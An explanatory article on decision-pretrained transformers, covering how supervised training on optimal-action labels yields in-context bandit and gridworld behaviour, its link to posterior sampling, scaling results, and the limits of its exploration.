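# What supervised decision pretraining shows about agency emerging from prediction objectives

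## What is a decision-pretrained transformer?

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network that predicts the best action in a decision problem from a record of earlier actions and their results. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. A transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, takes in a sequence and outputs a probability for each possible answer. A DPT is trained by ordinary supervised learning, in which the network receives many inputs paired with correct answers and an optimiser adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. The network never acts or earns a reward during this training. Yet when Lee and colleagues placed the trained network in unfamiliar problems and carried out the actions it predicted, it tried several options and settled on good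 ones.

A prediction objective is a training loss that rewards a model only for assigning high probability to given targets, regardless of what effects its outputs would have. Large language models are also first trained with such an objective, with text as the target. The DPT is therefore a small, fully specified case for studying whether prediction alone can produce something that behaves like an agent.

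### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The problems come from reinforcement learning, which studies how a system can learn to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard account, in which the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns each situation into probabilities over actions. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over the long run.

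The simplest such problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler chooses among several levers whose average payouts differ and are unknown to the gambler. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives a more everyday example, in which a news site picks one headline to show each visitor and gets a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Each headline is an "arm" with a fixed click rate that the site does not know. From each visitor, the site learns only about the headline it showed.

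Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, and the algorithm picks arm $a_t$ in round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If the best headline draws clicks from 10% of visitors and the site shows a thousand people a headline that draws clicks from 6%, its regret is 40 clicks. The shortfall is called regret because the site lost those clicks by not knowing at the outset which headline was best.

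A Markov decision process adds states. An action now earns a reward and also moves the system into a new state, from which different rewards can be reached. One example, from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), is a commuter looking for the fastest way to work. The intersection where she stands is the state, the road she takes next is the action, and the travel time is a negative reward. She cannot judge each road by itself, because a slow first road may lead to a fast second one.

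Lee and colleagues work with decision problems that end after a fixed number of steps, $H$. Each problem, which they call a task, has its own states, actions, rewards, rules for moving between states and starting point. The optimal policy for a task is the one with the highest expected total reward. A bandit is a task with a single state and a single step.

### Exploring and exploiting

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates why these problems are hard with a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the treatment she prescribes, but never how the same patient would have responded to another. Each decision therefore affects both the immediate result and the data she can learn from. She can explore, choosing a treatment for the data it will provide, or exploit, choosing the one that looks best on present evidence. Ordinary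 supervised learning has no such conflict because the learner is given a complete dataset and doesn't influence how it is collected.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, a player has tried one arm a thousand times with 600 successes, a second a thousand times with 400, and a third five times with two. A greedy player, who always takes the arm with the best record, will stay with the first more or less forever. The second arm isn't worth trying again, but the third could easily be better than the first, and the player can find out only by pulling it.

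Two well-known rules deal with this, and researchers compare the DPT with both. The upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is tried more often. In Slivkins's version, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so the barely tested third arm gets a bonus about fourteen times as large as the first arm's, and the rule tries it next. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) defines posterior sampling as choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence. In the example, this rule pulls the first arm about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second practically never. For bandits, it is usually called Thompson sampling, after the statistician who proposed it for clinical trials in 1933.

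### Learning from the context

Most algorithms for these problems learn by updating a network's weights or a table of running averages as they go. With in-context learning, a network instead adapts while it processes the prompt, and its weights don't change. For example, when a user gives a language model a few worked examples followed by a new question, the answer often fits the pattern of the examples.

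In-context reinforcement learning applies the same idea to decisions. The material in the prompt, called the context, is a record of states, actions and rewards from the current task. Moeini and colleagues treat it as the defining feature of in-context reinforcement learning that performance improves as the context grows. They report that the usual hypothesis is that the trained network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm internally each time it processes the record.

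There are two broad ways to train such a network. In reinforcement pretraining, the network acts in many tasks and an optimiser strengthens whatever led to reward. A network that explores well at the start of a task collects more reward by the end, so this training directly favours exploration. In supervised pretraining, which the DPT uses, the optimiser only raises the probability of a target action that the dataset supplies.

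### How Lee and colleagues train it

Each training example starts with a task drawn at random from a family of tasks. In the basic bandit experiment, a task has five arms. The experimenters draw each arm's average reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and add random noise to every reward. Because they generate the task, they know its hidden averages exactly.

Next they generate a context from that task, which consists of up to 500 pulls and the reward that followed each. The pulls don't have to follow a good strategy. For the basic bandits, a random procedure decides how often each arm is pulled, with extra weight on one randomly chosen arm, so some contexts cover the arms evenly and others consist mostly of one arm. Contexts can also come from an expert's demonstrations or from the history of another learning algorithm. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen,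 Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the procedure for bandits and allows any method of collection.

The third ingredient is a query state, the situation for which the model has to predict the best action. A bandit has only one state, so the query carries no information. The query matters in tasks with movement, such as Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with an invisible goal square. There, the query is a square drawn at random from the grid, independently of the context.

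A short program with access to the task's hidden parameters then supplies the label, which is the best action for the query state. In the bandit, this is the arm with the highest true average, even if that arm gave low rewards in the record or does not appear in it. In Dark Room, the program's rule is to move up or down to the goal's row, then left or right to the goal. The program uses privileged information, meaning facts about the task that the model does not have.

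*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) distinguishes the DPT from the most similar method, algorithm distillation, by the information used to choose the target action. In algorithm distillation, the target is the next action of a learning algorithm that has seen only the history so far. The DPT's labeller can ignore the history because it is given the optimal action.

Optimal labels are hard to obtain outside toy problems. Lee and colleagues also tried labels from agents they had trained on each task with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they report only a slight loss in performance. Researchers are still working on training with weaker data, as in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026).

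The last step is to fit the model. Write $D_j$ for the first $j$ interactions in the context, $s_{\text{query}}$ for the query state and $a^\star$ for the label. The model $M$, with weights $\theta$, outputs a probability for every action, and training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\!\left(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right)\right],$$

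where the expectation runs over random draws of task, context, query state and label. The term inside the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over five arms pays about 1.6. If it puts 90% on the labelled arm it pays about 0.1, and if it puts only 1% there it pays about 4.6, so the loss punishes confident mistakes heavily.

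The sum over $j$ means that the model has to predict the same label after one interaction, after two, and so on up to the full record. A single pass through the transformer yields all these predictions, because its output at each position depends only on what came earlier in the sequence. After one or two pulls, the record is too short to reliably identify the best of five arms. The model then minimises its average loss by giving each arm the probability that it is the labelled one. Posterior sampling uses these same probabilities.

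The formula contains neither a reward term nor any credit for the consequences of an output, both of which one might expect in the training of an agent. Rewards do appear in the model's inputs, and they determine the labels, since "best action" means best by reward. But the loss would look the same if the labels named the worst action. If the model puts 90% on the second arm, nobody pulls that arm, and no later record changes. The experimenters collected every context before the model made its first prediction, so during training the model cannot act or discover that an experiment that lowers reward now can lead to more reward later.

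### Putting the predictions to work

After training, the experimenters keep the weights fixed and place the model in a new task in one of two ways.

In offline deployment, the model receives a record that someone else collected, such as a news site's old click logs, and adds nothing to it. In each state, the surrounding program takes the action to which the model gives the highest probability.

Online deployment starts with an empty context. In the five-armed bandit, the model's first output should be close to 20% for each arm, because nothing yet distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues describe this output as the model's prior. The program then samples an arm from these probabilities, pulls it, and adds the arm and its reward to the context. The model reads the updated context and outputs new probabilities, and the cycle repeats. In tasks with several steps, Lee and colleagues' program adds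 the new experience at the end of each episode.

Online, the model samples from its own predictions, and those samples affect its next input. This differs from training in two ways. The program now carries out the model's output as an instruction, whereas in training the output was just an answer to a question about the task. The records in the model's context also now come from its own choices instead of someone else's. Lee and colleagues list this second change among the mismatches between training and use that could have caused trouble.

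The rule for turning probabilities into actions lies outside the network. The experimenters use the same weights in both modes and choose whether to take the most likely action or sample one from the probabilities. How much of the exploration is due to that choice is a separate question. In the bandit experiments, the online version's regret was about as low as that of the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling, which are designed to explore.

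### A weak claim and a strong claim

People can draw two quite different conclusions from this about prediction and agency.

The weak claim is that a model trained only to predict can behave in a goal-directed way, so one clear example would establish it. Someone who doubts that the DPT is such an example could argue that its behaviour doesn't amount to pursuing a goal, or that the goal comes from the labeller and the sampling rule.

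The strong claim is that predicting ordinary data tends to produce agents. Ordinary data is data that exists without an experimenter's help, such as text, logs and recordings of what people did. A single success in a purpose-built setting cannot settle a claim about such a general tendency. The prediction targets in ordinary data are whatever somebody wrote or did next. Some of those actions were good, but many were not, and nobody has used the hidden facts to replace each one with the best available action. Lee and colleagues do not assert the strong claim. They write that the implications of their findings for existing foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) need further investigation.

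One can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one, and later evidence bears on them differently. Tests on DPTs are mostly relevant to the weak claim because they show what kind of behaviour DPTs produce. For example, Chen and colleagues found that trained DPTs fail statistical tests that an exact posterior sampler would pass. The evidence that matters most for the strong claim comes from models that learned from recorded behaviour or text, with no informed labeller to supply the best action.

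## What can it do that it was not trained to do?

Each experiment by Lee and colleagues combines something the DPT was trained on with something it was not, and the results are surprising only to the extent that the untrained part is.

What the model can do also depends on how new the task is. Experimenters draw tasks from a family, such as all five-armed bandits with average rewards between 0 and 1. A bandit with five new averages is a new task in a known family, while a task with different kinds of actions or observations belongs to a new family. Nearly all the evidence concerns new tasks in known families.

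### Bandits with five arms

In the basic bandit, the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 0.3. An arm with an average of 0.5 pays between 0.2 and 0.8 about two-thirds of the time, so a single pull is weak evidence of an arm's average. Lee and colleagues used a small transformer, with four layers and an internal vector of 32 numbers for each interaction. They trained it on 100,000 examples and tested it on 200 bandits.

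The offline test compared the DPT's choices with those of three rules. The first takes the arm with the highest average in the record. The second, the lower-confidence-bound rule, subtracts a penalty from the average of each rarely tried arm, so it tends to avoid arms with little data. The third was Thompson sampling. The DPT lost less reward than the first two and about as much as Thompson sampling. If one arm paid 0.9 on its only pull and another averaged 0.8 over a hundred pulls, the highest-average rule takes the first, although the second is the better choice. The DPT had learned to discount such flukes. This is what it was trained to do, since the test records came from the same random procedure as the training contexts and only the particular bandits were new.

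When the model chose its own pulls online, it performed about as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. Its training had included making uncertain predictions from short records, but not choosing pulls.

The comparison somewhat favored the DPT, which had seen 100,000 examples from the same distribution as the test bandits. Thompson sampling used a bell-shaped prior with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape, and Lee and colleagues set the size of the upper-confidence-bound bonus by trying a few values. Not every training run matches Thompson sampling, either. When Chen and colleagues trained a DPT with the default settings, its regret and the probabilities it gave each arm both differed from Thompson sampling's. One of their own variants tracked Thompson sampling's regret closely but still failed their statistical tests, so equal regret does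 not establish that a model is doing posterior sampling.

Lee and colleagues also changed the rewards at test time. The DPT was about as robust as Thompson sampling to noise levels absent from training. It also did well, online and offline, when every reward was either 0 or 1, even though it had trained only on rewards drawn from a bell curve. These tests were slightly outside the training family, but there were still five arms, and the best was still the one with the highest average reward.

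This robustness has limits. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, trained DPTs on similar bandits and raised the noise at test time, in some tests to a standard deviation of about 0.95. Average regret rose with the noise, as expected, but it rose faster for the DPT than for a variant trained with a bonus for favouring arms whose rewards were hard to predict. The difference was small when the training contexts were varied and exploratory, and much larger when they were long and dominated by an expert's choices. At the highest noise levels, the variant lost most of its advantage. A DPT's tolerance of unfamiliar noise therefore seems to depend on the variety of its training contexts. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also describes a mismatch between training and test data as a problem that earlier work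 had largely ignored or left unsolved.

### Arms with a hidden pattern

In the five-armed bandit, the reward of one arm reveals nothing about the others. A linear bandit links them. Each arm $a$ has a short list of numbers $\phi(a)$, called its features, and each task has a hidden list $\theta$ of the same length. The arm's average reward comes from multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

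$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid a] = \langle \theta, \phi(a) \rangle.$$

Suppose each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, and three arms have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the first arm averages 0.5 and the second −0.2, the third must average 0.3, and a player who knows the features can work this out without pulling it. Lee and colleagues used ten arms with two features each, so such a player has to learn two weights instead of ten separate averages.

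The training contexts came from running Thompson sampling for 200 pulls per task, in a version that treats the ten arms as unrelated. The model was never given the features. In new tasks, its online regret was still well below that of Thompson sampling and close to that of LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound rule for linear bandits that receives the features as input.

The model outperformed the algorithm that had produced its contexts. Its training labels gave the best arm in each task, which makes this result much less surprising than if it had been trained to imitate that algorithm. Across a million examples, those labels provide plenty of evidence about how the rewards of some arms predict which other arm is best. The features stayed the same in every task, in training and at test, so the model could learn this pattern once in its weights and reuse it.

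Every pull in the contexts came from an algorithm that ignored the pattern, and the labels included no example of exploring with the pattern in mind. The trained model's own pulls were still more efficient than the algorithm's. Lee and colleagues did not test the model on arms with a different set of features, which would have been much harder because the pattern stored in the weights would no longer apply.

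### Searching a dark room

Dark Room, the grid with a hidden goal, requires a sequence of moves. In each 100-step episode, the model observes only its position, can move in four directions or stay put, and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal square. Lee and colleagues used 80 of the squares as goals in training and held out the other 20 for testing. The training contexts were random walks of 100 steps, about a thousand for each goal.

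In the offline setting, the model received further random walks, this time from tasks with held-out goals. These walks had earned an average of 1.1, so they barely touched the goal. With them as context, the model earned an average of 61.5. Even the farthest corner is only 18 steps from the start, so a perfect player would have earned more than 80. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the model cannot learn where the goal is from a walk that never crosses it. The model went straight to the goal when its context included a visit there, and its return was close to the maximum when the context contained an expert's demonstrations.

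The model was trained directly, through its labels, to work out the way to the goal from a random walk. It clearly generalised within this family of tasks, doing almost as well on 20 new goal squares as on the 80 training goals they were scattered among.

Online, the model had to find the goal itself, and Lee and colleagues compared it with three other methods on the held-out goals:

- Algorithm Distillation, the DPT's closest relative, trains a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm.
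- RL² is a recurrent network that trains on reward itself. It learns to adapt to a task within four consecutive episodes.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that starts from scratch in every task.

The DPT solved the tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². PPO made no significant progress in 40 episodes.

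The PPO result mainly shows how hard it is to learn the task from scratch. PPO had only 4,000 steps over its forty episodes, and it learns a Dark Room task when given 100,000. RL² is a more informative comparison because, unlike the DPT's, its training directly rewards good exploration. However, RL² had only four episodes in which to adapt. The DPT still outperformed Algorithm Distillation when both were trained on data from PPO agents, so its advantage did not depend on perfect labels.

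The model could search even though it was not trained to. Its training contexts were aimless walks and every label was a step towards a known goal, so it was never shown a systematic search.

In another version, the goal stays in one corner but the controls are scrambled, so that the action for "left" might move the model up. From 100 recorded steps, the DPT inferred the best policy for all 20 held-out scramblings and achieved a return of 83, the same as the optimal policy. Online, its return rose to nearly that level within an episode once it had identified the scrambling. The DPT had trained on other scramblings, though not on these 20.

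Lee and colleagues found that network size hardly affected performance in Dark Room, but performance dropped when they cut the training set to a tenth of its size, or 10,000 examples.

### Images and stitched routes

In Miniworld, the model sees images of 25 by 25 pixels instead of grid positions. It starts in the middle of a simulated room with a box of a different colour in each corner, and it can turn or move forward. It earns reward only near one of the boxes and has to discover which one. The DPT solved the task offline from both random and expert records, and online it learned more efficiently than Algorithm Distillation and RL².

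Miniworld has only four tasks, one for each box, and all four were in the training data. The experiment shows that the method works with images and that the model can find out by acting which of the four tasks it is in, but it does not test the model on new tasks.

Lee and colleagues also tested stitching, which means joining parts of recorded routes into a route that nobody recorded. They built a Dark Room with three possible tasks and pretrained a model on expert demonstrations of two of them. They then tested it on the third task while its context held only demonstrations of the other two. The model put together a new and optimal route to the goal. Of all their experiments, this one required the model to go furthest beyond its demonstrations, but it also has the least evidence, because they illustrate a single route and give no success rate.

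### Hundreds of tasks

All of these tasks are small. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained the largest DPT so far, a model with 928 million parameters, on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, simulated walking robots, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. They used 709.7 million time steps of training data and reserved 46 further tasks for testing.

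The basic method is the same, but for most of these tasks nobody can look up the best action. Polubarov and colleagues instead used the actions of a skilled demonstrator as labels for each task. The demonstrator was usually an agent they had trained with reinforcement learning. To produce the contexts, they added varying amounts of random noise to the demonstrator's actions, so that the contexts include poor behaviour as well as good.

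They also needed a new kind of output. A bandit model can list a probability for every arm, but a robot's motor commands are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible actions. Their model uses flow matching, which starts with a vector of random numbers and turns it into an action through a series of small adjustments. In training, they blend a random vector $x_0$ with the labelled action $a^\star$ in a random proportion $t$, and the network learns to predict the direction from one to the other:

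$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^\star, \qquad \text{loss} = \left\lVert v(h, x_t, t) - (a^\star - x_0) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the transformer's internal summary of the context and the query, and $v$ is the predicted direction. The loss contains no reward, as in the original DPT. Each action starts from fresh random numbers, so the output is always a sample, much as Lee and colleagues' program samples an arm.

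Polubarov and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the demonstrator's score. On the training tasks, the model started with an empty context and improved over successive episodes in most domains. In four of the ten domains, it performed almost as well as the demonstrator from the first episode, so learning in context explains little of its performance there.

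On held-out tasks, the model first received up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. It scored 102% of the demonstrator's level in driving, 100% in ControlGym, a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains about energy use in buildings. It also beat the team's earlier model, which used Algorithm Distillation, in three of the domains the two models shared. On Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a robot arm, it scored 63% higher than the earlier model.

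Runs with demonstrations mostly measure imitation, because a demonstration shows the model what to do. Runs from an empty context are a better test of whether it can find out for itself. In eight of the ten domains, they went about as well as the runs with demonstrations. Scores vary a great deal, largely with how different the held-out tasks are from the training tasks.

| Domain | What was new in the held-out tasks | Scores from an empty context |
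|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant control) | A setting of 80 to 100 instead of 0 to 75 | 1.0 |
| MuJoCo (simulated robots) | Changed gravity and viscosity | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | New road layouts | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| CityLearn (building energy) | Later months of the same data | 0.8 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | The same buildings in mixed weather | −0.1 to 1.2 |
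| Kinetix (two-dimensional physics puzzles) | Six new puzzles | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Five new manipulation tasks | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| HumEnv (simulated human body) | Three new poses or movements | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | New tasks with doors and a kettle | −1.3 to 0.3 |

In the first four rows, the held-out tasks are training tasks with different settings, and the model did nearly as well as the demonstrator. In the last three, the model needed a new skill and mostly failed, in two cases doing worse than random. Kinetix falls in between. The model fully solved only one of its six puzzles, which involves moving an arm, and the training set included three similar arm puzzles. On ControlGym, which is not in the table, the model matched the demonstrator on two of the three held-out tasks, an aircraft and a cable, after training on other versions of both.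 It scored −4.5 on the third, a problem based on the Schrödinger equation.

Demonstrations raised the model's scores on some Meta-World tasks. On hand-insert, it scored 0.1 from an empty context and 1.0 with demonstrations, but on bin-picking and box-close it scored zero either way. The model was also tested on the 45 training tasks with only the position of the goal changed. On five of them, including pushing a coffee cup and sweeping an object into a hole, it scored about zero without demonstrations and matched the demonstrator with them. It could evidently carry out the movements, but it did not discover by trial and error what the situation required.

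Polubarov and colleagues similarly conclude that models of this kind are strong at exploitation but limited in exploring at test time. They also note that other researchers say nobody should expect a system to adapt to the five held-out Meta-World tasks without extra information. More data might improve the weak scores, because the model saw less than one time step of data per parameter, while research on large language models puts the best ratio at about 20 units of data per parameter.

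Polubarov and colleagues also examined how the model's uncertainty changes. For a fixed observation, they drew 100 actions with an empty context and again after 10, 100 and 500 steps of demonstrations. The actions were widely spread at first and became more and more alike. The researchers consider this consistent with posterior sampling, but almost any model that uses its context would become more certain as demonstrations accumulate.

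### New families

None of these experiments shows a DPT succeeding in an entirely new family. The bandit model has exactly five outputs, so it cannot represent a sixth arm. *Vintix II* has the same problem on a larger scale. It covers ten domains by using separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share an observation and action format. One held-out task, in which one robot hand passes an object to the other, had a format that no training task shared. The model could not attempt it, so Polubarov and colleagues entered a score of zero. They list the inability to transfer to unseen domains as a limit of current models.

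There is a theoretical argument that one set of weights could serve several domains. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, consider a simpler problem than choosing actions, which is to estimate how much reward a fixed policy will collect from a given state. Call this estimate $V(s)$. A standard method compares successive estimates along a recorded path and corrects them wherever they disagree with the reward received:

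$$b_j = r_j + \gamma V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \sum_j b_j\,\kappa(s_j, s).$$

The error $b_j$ is the reward at step $j$ plus the estimated value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, minus the estimated value of the current one. The kernel function $\kappa$ measures how similar two states are, so each error mostly changes the estimates for states similar to the one at step $j$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

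He and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out one such correction in each layer, with weights that do not depend on the task, because all the information about the task comes from the context. The same weights can therefore handle tasks from different domains if a single kernel suits them all. When they applied such a transformer to several Meta-World tasks, the errors shrank as the theory predicts.

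This is still a long way from a DPT that can act in a new family. He and colleagues constructed the weights by hand, and their transformer only evaluates a policy that someone else has chosen. Their "domains" are also more alike than the word suggests. They treat placing an object on a shelf and pressing a button with the same robot arm as separate domains, while Polubarov and colleagues count these as two tasks within one domain. But He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kirsch and colleagues in which a transformer trained only on tasks with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, adapted to quite different problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. When He and colleagues trained a model on one Meta-World task and applied it to others, transfer succeeded or failed depending on how well the learned kernel suited the new task.

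## Does it explore in order to learn?

A DPT that gathers its own context tries several arms before it settles on one, because its predictions are uncertain at first and the surrounding program draws actions at random from them. A person who did the same would probably be trying to find out which arm is best, but the DPT's behaviour doesn't need that explanation. Drawing actions this way works well in ordinary bandits, but it can fail badly when the most informative action could never be the best one.

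### Why uncertain predictions produce exploration

Many different tasks can produce the same record of pulls and rewards, and their best arms may differ. Take all the training examples that share one record. Let $p(a)$ be the fraction of them in which arm $a$ is the label, and let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to arm $a$. The model's average loss on these examples is

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

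The first term on the right measures how uncertain the label is given the record, and training cannot change it. The second is zero if $q$ equals $p$ for every arm and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each arm the probability that it is best given the record, and drawing an arm from those probabilities is posterior sampling.

Suppose there are two arms and each payout is worth 1. Arm A pays out half the time in every task. Arm B is good in 40% of tasks, where it pays out 90% of the time, and bad in the other 60%, where it pays out 10% of the time. Before the first pull, an ideal model assigns A a probability of 60% and B 40%, because the label is A in 60% of tasks and B in 40%.

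If the program always takes the most likely action, it pulls A. The result carries no information about B, so the next prediction is still 60% to 40%, and the program pulls A forever. In the tasks where B is good, this loses 0.4 per round.

If the program samples instead, it has a 40% chance of trying B in each round. Once it does, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that B is the better arm:

$$P(\text{B best}\mid\text{payout})=\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.1}\approx0.86,\qquad P(\text{B best}\mid\text{no payout})=\frac{0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.9}\approx0.07.$$

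The program pulls B 86% of the time after a payout and 7% of the time after a failure. A good arm fails on its first pull one time in ten. When that happens, the program still returns to it about once every 14 or 15 rounds, and one payout raises the probability of a pull back to 40%.

The network is identical in both cases, so the exploration depends on the sampling as well as on the predictions. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) uses a very similar pair of arms to show why randomness matters. It considers rules in which the same beliefs always lead to the same arm, regardless of the round. If such a rule picks A at some belief, the pull reveals nothing, so the belief stays the same and the rule picks A forever. If it picks B at every belief, it keeps pulling B even when B is bad. Either way, for some starting belief, regret grows in proportion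 to the number of rounds.

A player who explores in order to learn would also consider how many rounds are left. In the example, A is the better choice in the last round because its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.42 for B. With two rounds left, B is the better first choice. Pulling B and then choosing the arm that looks better gives an average total reward of 1.04, compared with 1 for pulling A twice. The ideal DPT gives B a probability of 40% in both situations, because its training label is the task's best arm, which is the same however many rounds remain.

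### What Lee and colleagues proved

Lee and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem that also covers tasks with several steps. Their Theorem 1 compares a DPT with a posterior sampler whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. Let $D$ be the record so far, $\tau_c$ the current task, and $\xi_H$ a sequence of states and actions over one episode. Under certain assumptions,

$$P_{\text{posterior sampling}}(\xi_H\mid D,\tau_c)=P_{\text{DPT}}(\xi_H\mid D,\tau_c)$$

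for every possible sequence. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell the two apart.

The most demanding assumption is that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, so that its output is correct for every record and query. In support, Lee and colleagues cite a result that the average error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. But that average is over the training records, and the records that a DPT creates for itself may be rare among them. Its predictions on those records could be poor while the average error stays low. Wang, Pan and colleagues tested a remedy in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*. Partway through training, they started mixing in records that the model had generated, labelled with the optimal actions as usual. This lowered regret in several kinds of task, including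 when they trained a DPT on 20-armed bandits.

The theorem also requires that whoever chose each action in the training contexts saw only the record up to that point. Lee and colleagues call such contexts compliant. The choice of arm in them adds no evidence about the task beyond what the record already contains. Random pulls and Thompson sampling produce compliant contexts. An expert who already knows the best arm breaks the requirement, because the arm the expert pulls most often is probably the best one, whatever rewards the record shows. Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm. Offline, it behaved much like the lower-confidence-bound rule, which avoids rarely tried arms.

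They also prove that all compliant ways of collecting contexts lead to the same ideal model if they can produce the same records. In theory, contexts full of aimless pulls are therefore as good as contexts from a skilled explorer, so an ideal DPT's exploration cannot come from examples of exploring in its training data.

To match posterior sampling on tasks with several steps, DPT needs a change to its training method. A posterior sampler draws one possible task at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for that task until the end. The original DPT samples afresh at each step, so in Dark Room it might step towards one possible goal and then towards another. In the theorem's version, the model also receives the states it has visited and the actions it has taken in the current episode. During training, the labeller supplies those actions and they are always optimal, so the model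 also treats its own actions as optimal when it is used. This makes it stick to its first guess about the task, although in other settings treating one's own outputs as evidence is an error known as self-delusion. The two versions are identical for bandits, which have only one step. For longer tasks, Lee and colleagues describe the original method as a convenient approximation.

Later work often adopts the conclusion. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a pretrained model's decisions as equivalent to forming a probability distribution over tasks, sampling one task and following its optimal policy. The theorem supports this as a description of ideal behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network contains a list of possible tasks or picks one. A network could output the right probability for each arm without doing either, and in a bandit the only random draw happens in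 the program that runs the network.

### An arm that is useful only for what it reveals

In an ordinary bandit, a player learns about an arm by pulling it, so a posterior sampler and a player looking for information behave similarly. Russo and Van Roy constructed a problem in which they behave differently. One of $K$ ordinary arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0. An extra arm pays $1/(2j)$ if arm $j$ is the winner, so a payout of 1/14 means that arm 7 is the winner. A single pull of the extra arm always identifies the best arm, but the extra arm is never the best arm itself because it pays at most 1/2.

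If a DPT were trained on such tasks, the extra arm would never be the label, so the loss would push that arm's probability towards zero. The DPT would spread its probability over the ordinary arms that the record has not yet ruled out. If it sampled from them, it would make 5 wrong pulls on average before finding the winner among 11 ordinary arms, and 500 among 1,001. A player looking for information pulls the extra arm once and then the winner, however many ordinary arms there are.

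The DPT could learn to use the extra arm's payout if its training contexts included pulls of that arm, because the payout always matches the label. An ideal model with a payout of 1/14 in its context would put all its probability on arm 7. A real network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so it might occasionally pull the extra arm by chance and benefit from the result. But nothing in its training makes it more likely to pull an arm because the result would be useful.

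In this version of the problem, pulling the extra arm first doesn't sacrifice any immediate reward. With 11 ordinary arms, its average reward at the start is about 0.14, compared with about 0.09 for an ordinary arm, so a greedy player who cared only about the next reward would begin with it. The DPT doesn't, because its training labels are the best choices for someone who already knows the winner and so has no use for the extra arm. If the extra arm's rewards were a hundred times smaller, pulling it would mean giving up some immediate reward for information. The DPT would still avoid it, even though a player with enough rounds left would still benefit from pulling it first.

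Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule never pull the extra arm either, so the DPT does no worse here than two standard methods of exploration. Both methods restrict themselves to arms that might be best. Russo and Van Roy propose a different rule, information-directed sampling, which chooses a distribution over actions, $\pi$, to minimise

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}.$$

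Here $\Delta(\pi)$ is the regret expected in the current round, and $g(\pi)$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best. With 11 ordinary arms, the first pull of an ordinary arm gives 0.44 bits of information on average, and the extra arm gives 3.46 bits. Expected regret is similar, at 0.91 for an ordinary arm and 0.86 for the extra arm. The ratio is about 1.9 for an ordinary arm and 0.2 for the extra one, so the rule selects the extra arm.

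Russo and Van Roy admit that this example is somewhat contrived, but they also give a more practical one. A shop repeatedly shows a customer several products without knowing the customer's type. If it knew the type, it would fill the display with products for that type, so Thompson sampling only tries displays aimed at a single type. A mixed display of $m$ products would test several types at once, and the shop would learn roughly $m$ times faster. A labeller who knows the customer's type would never choose a mixed display, so a DPT trained on that labeller's choices would not learn to use one.

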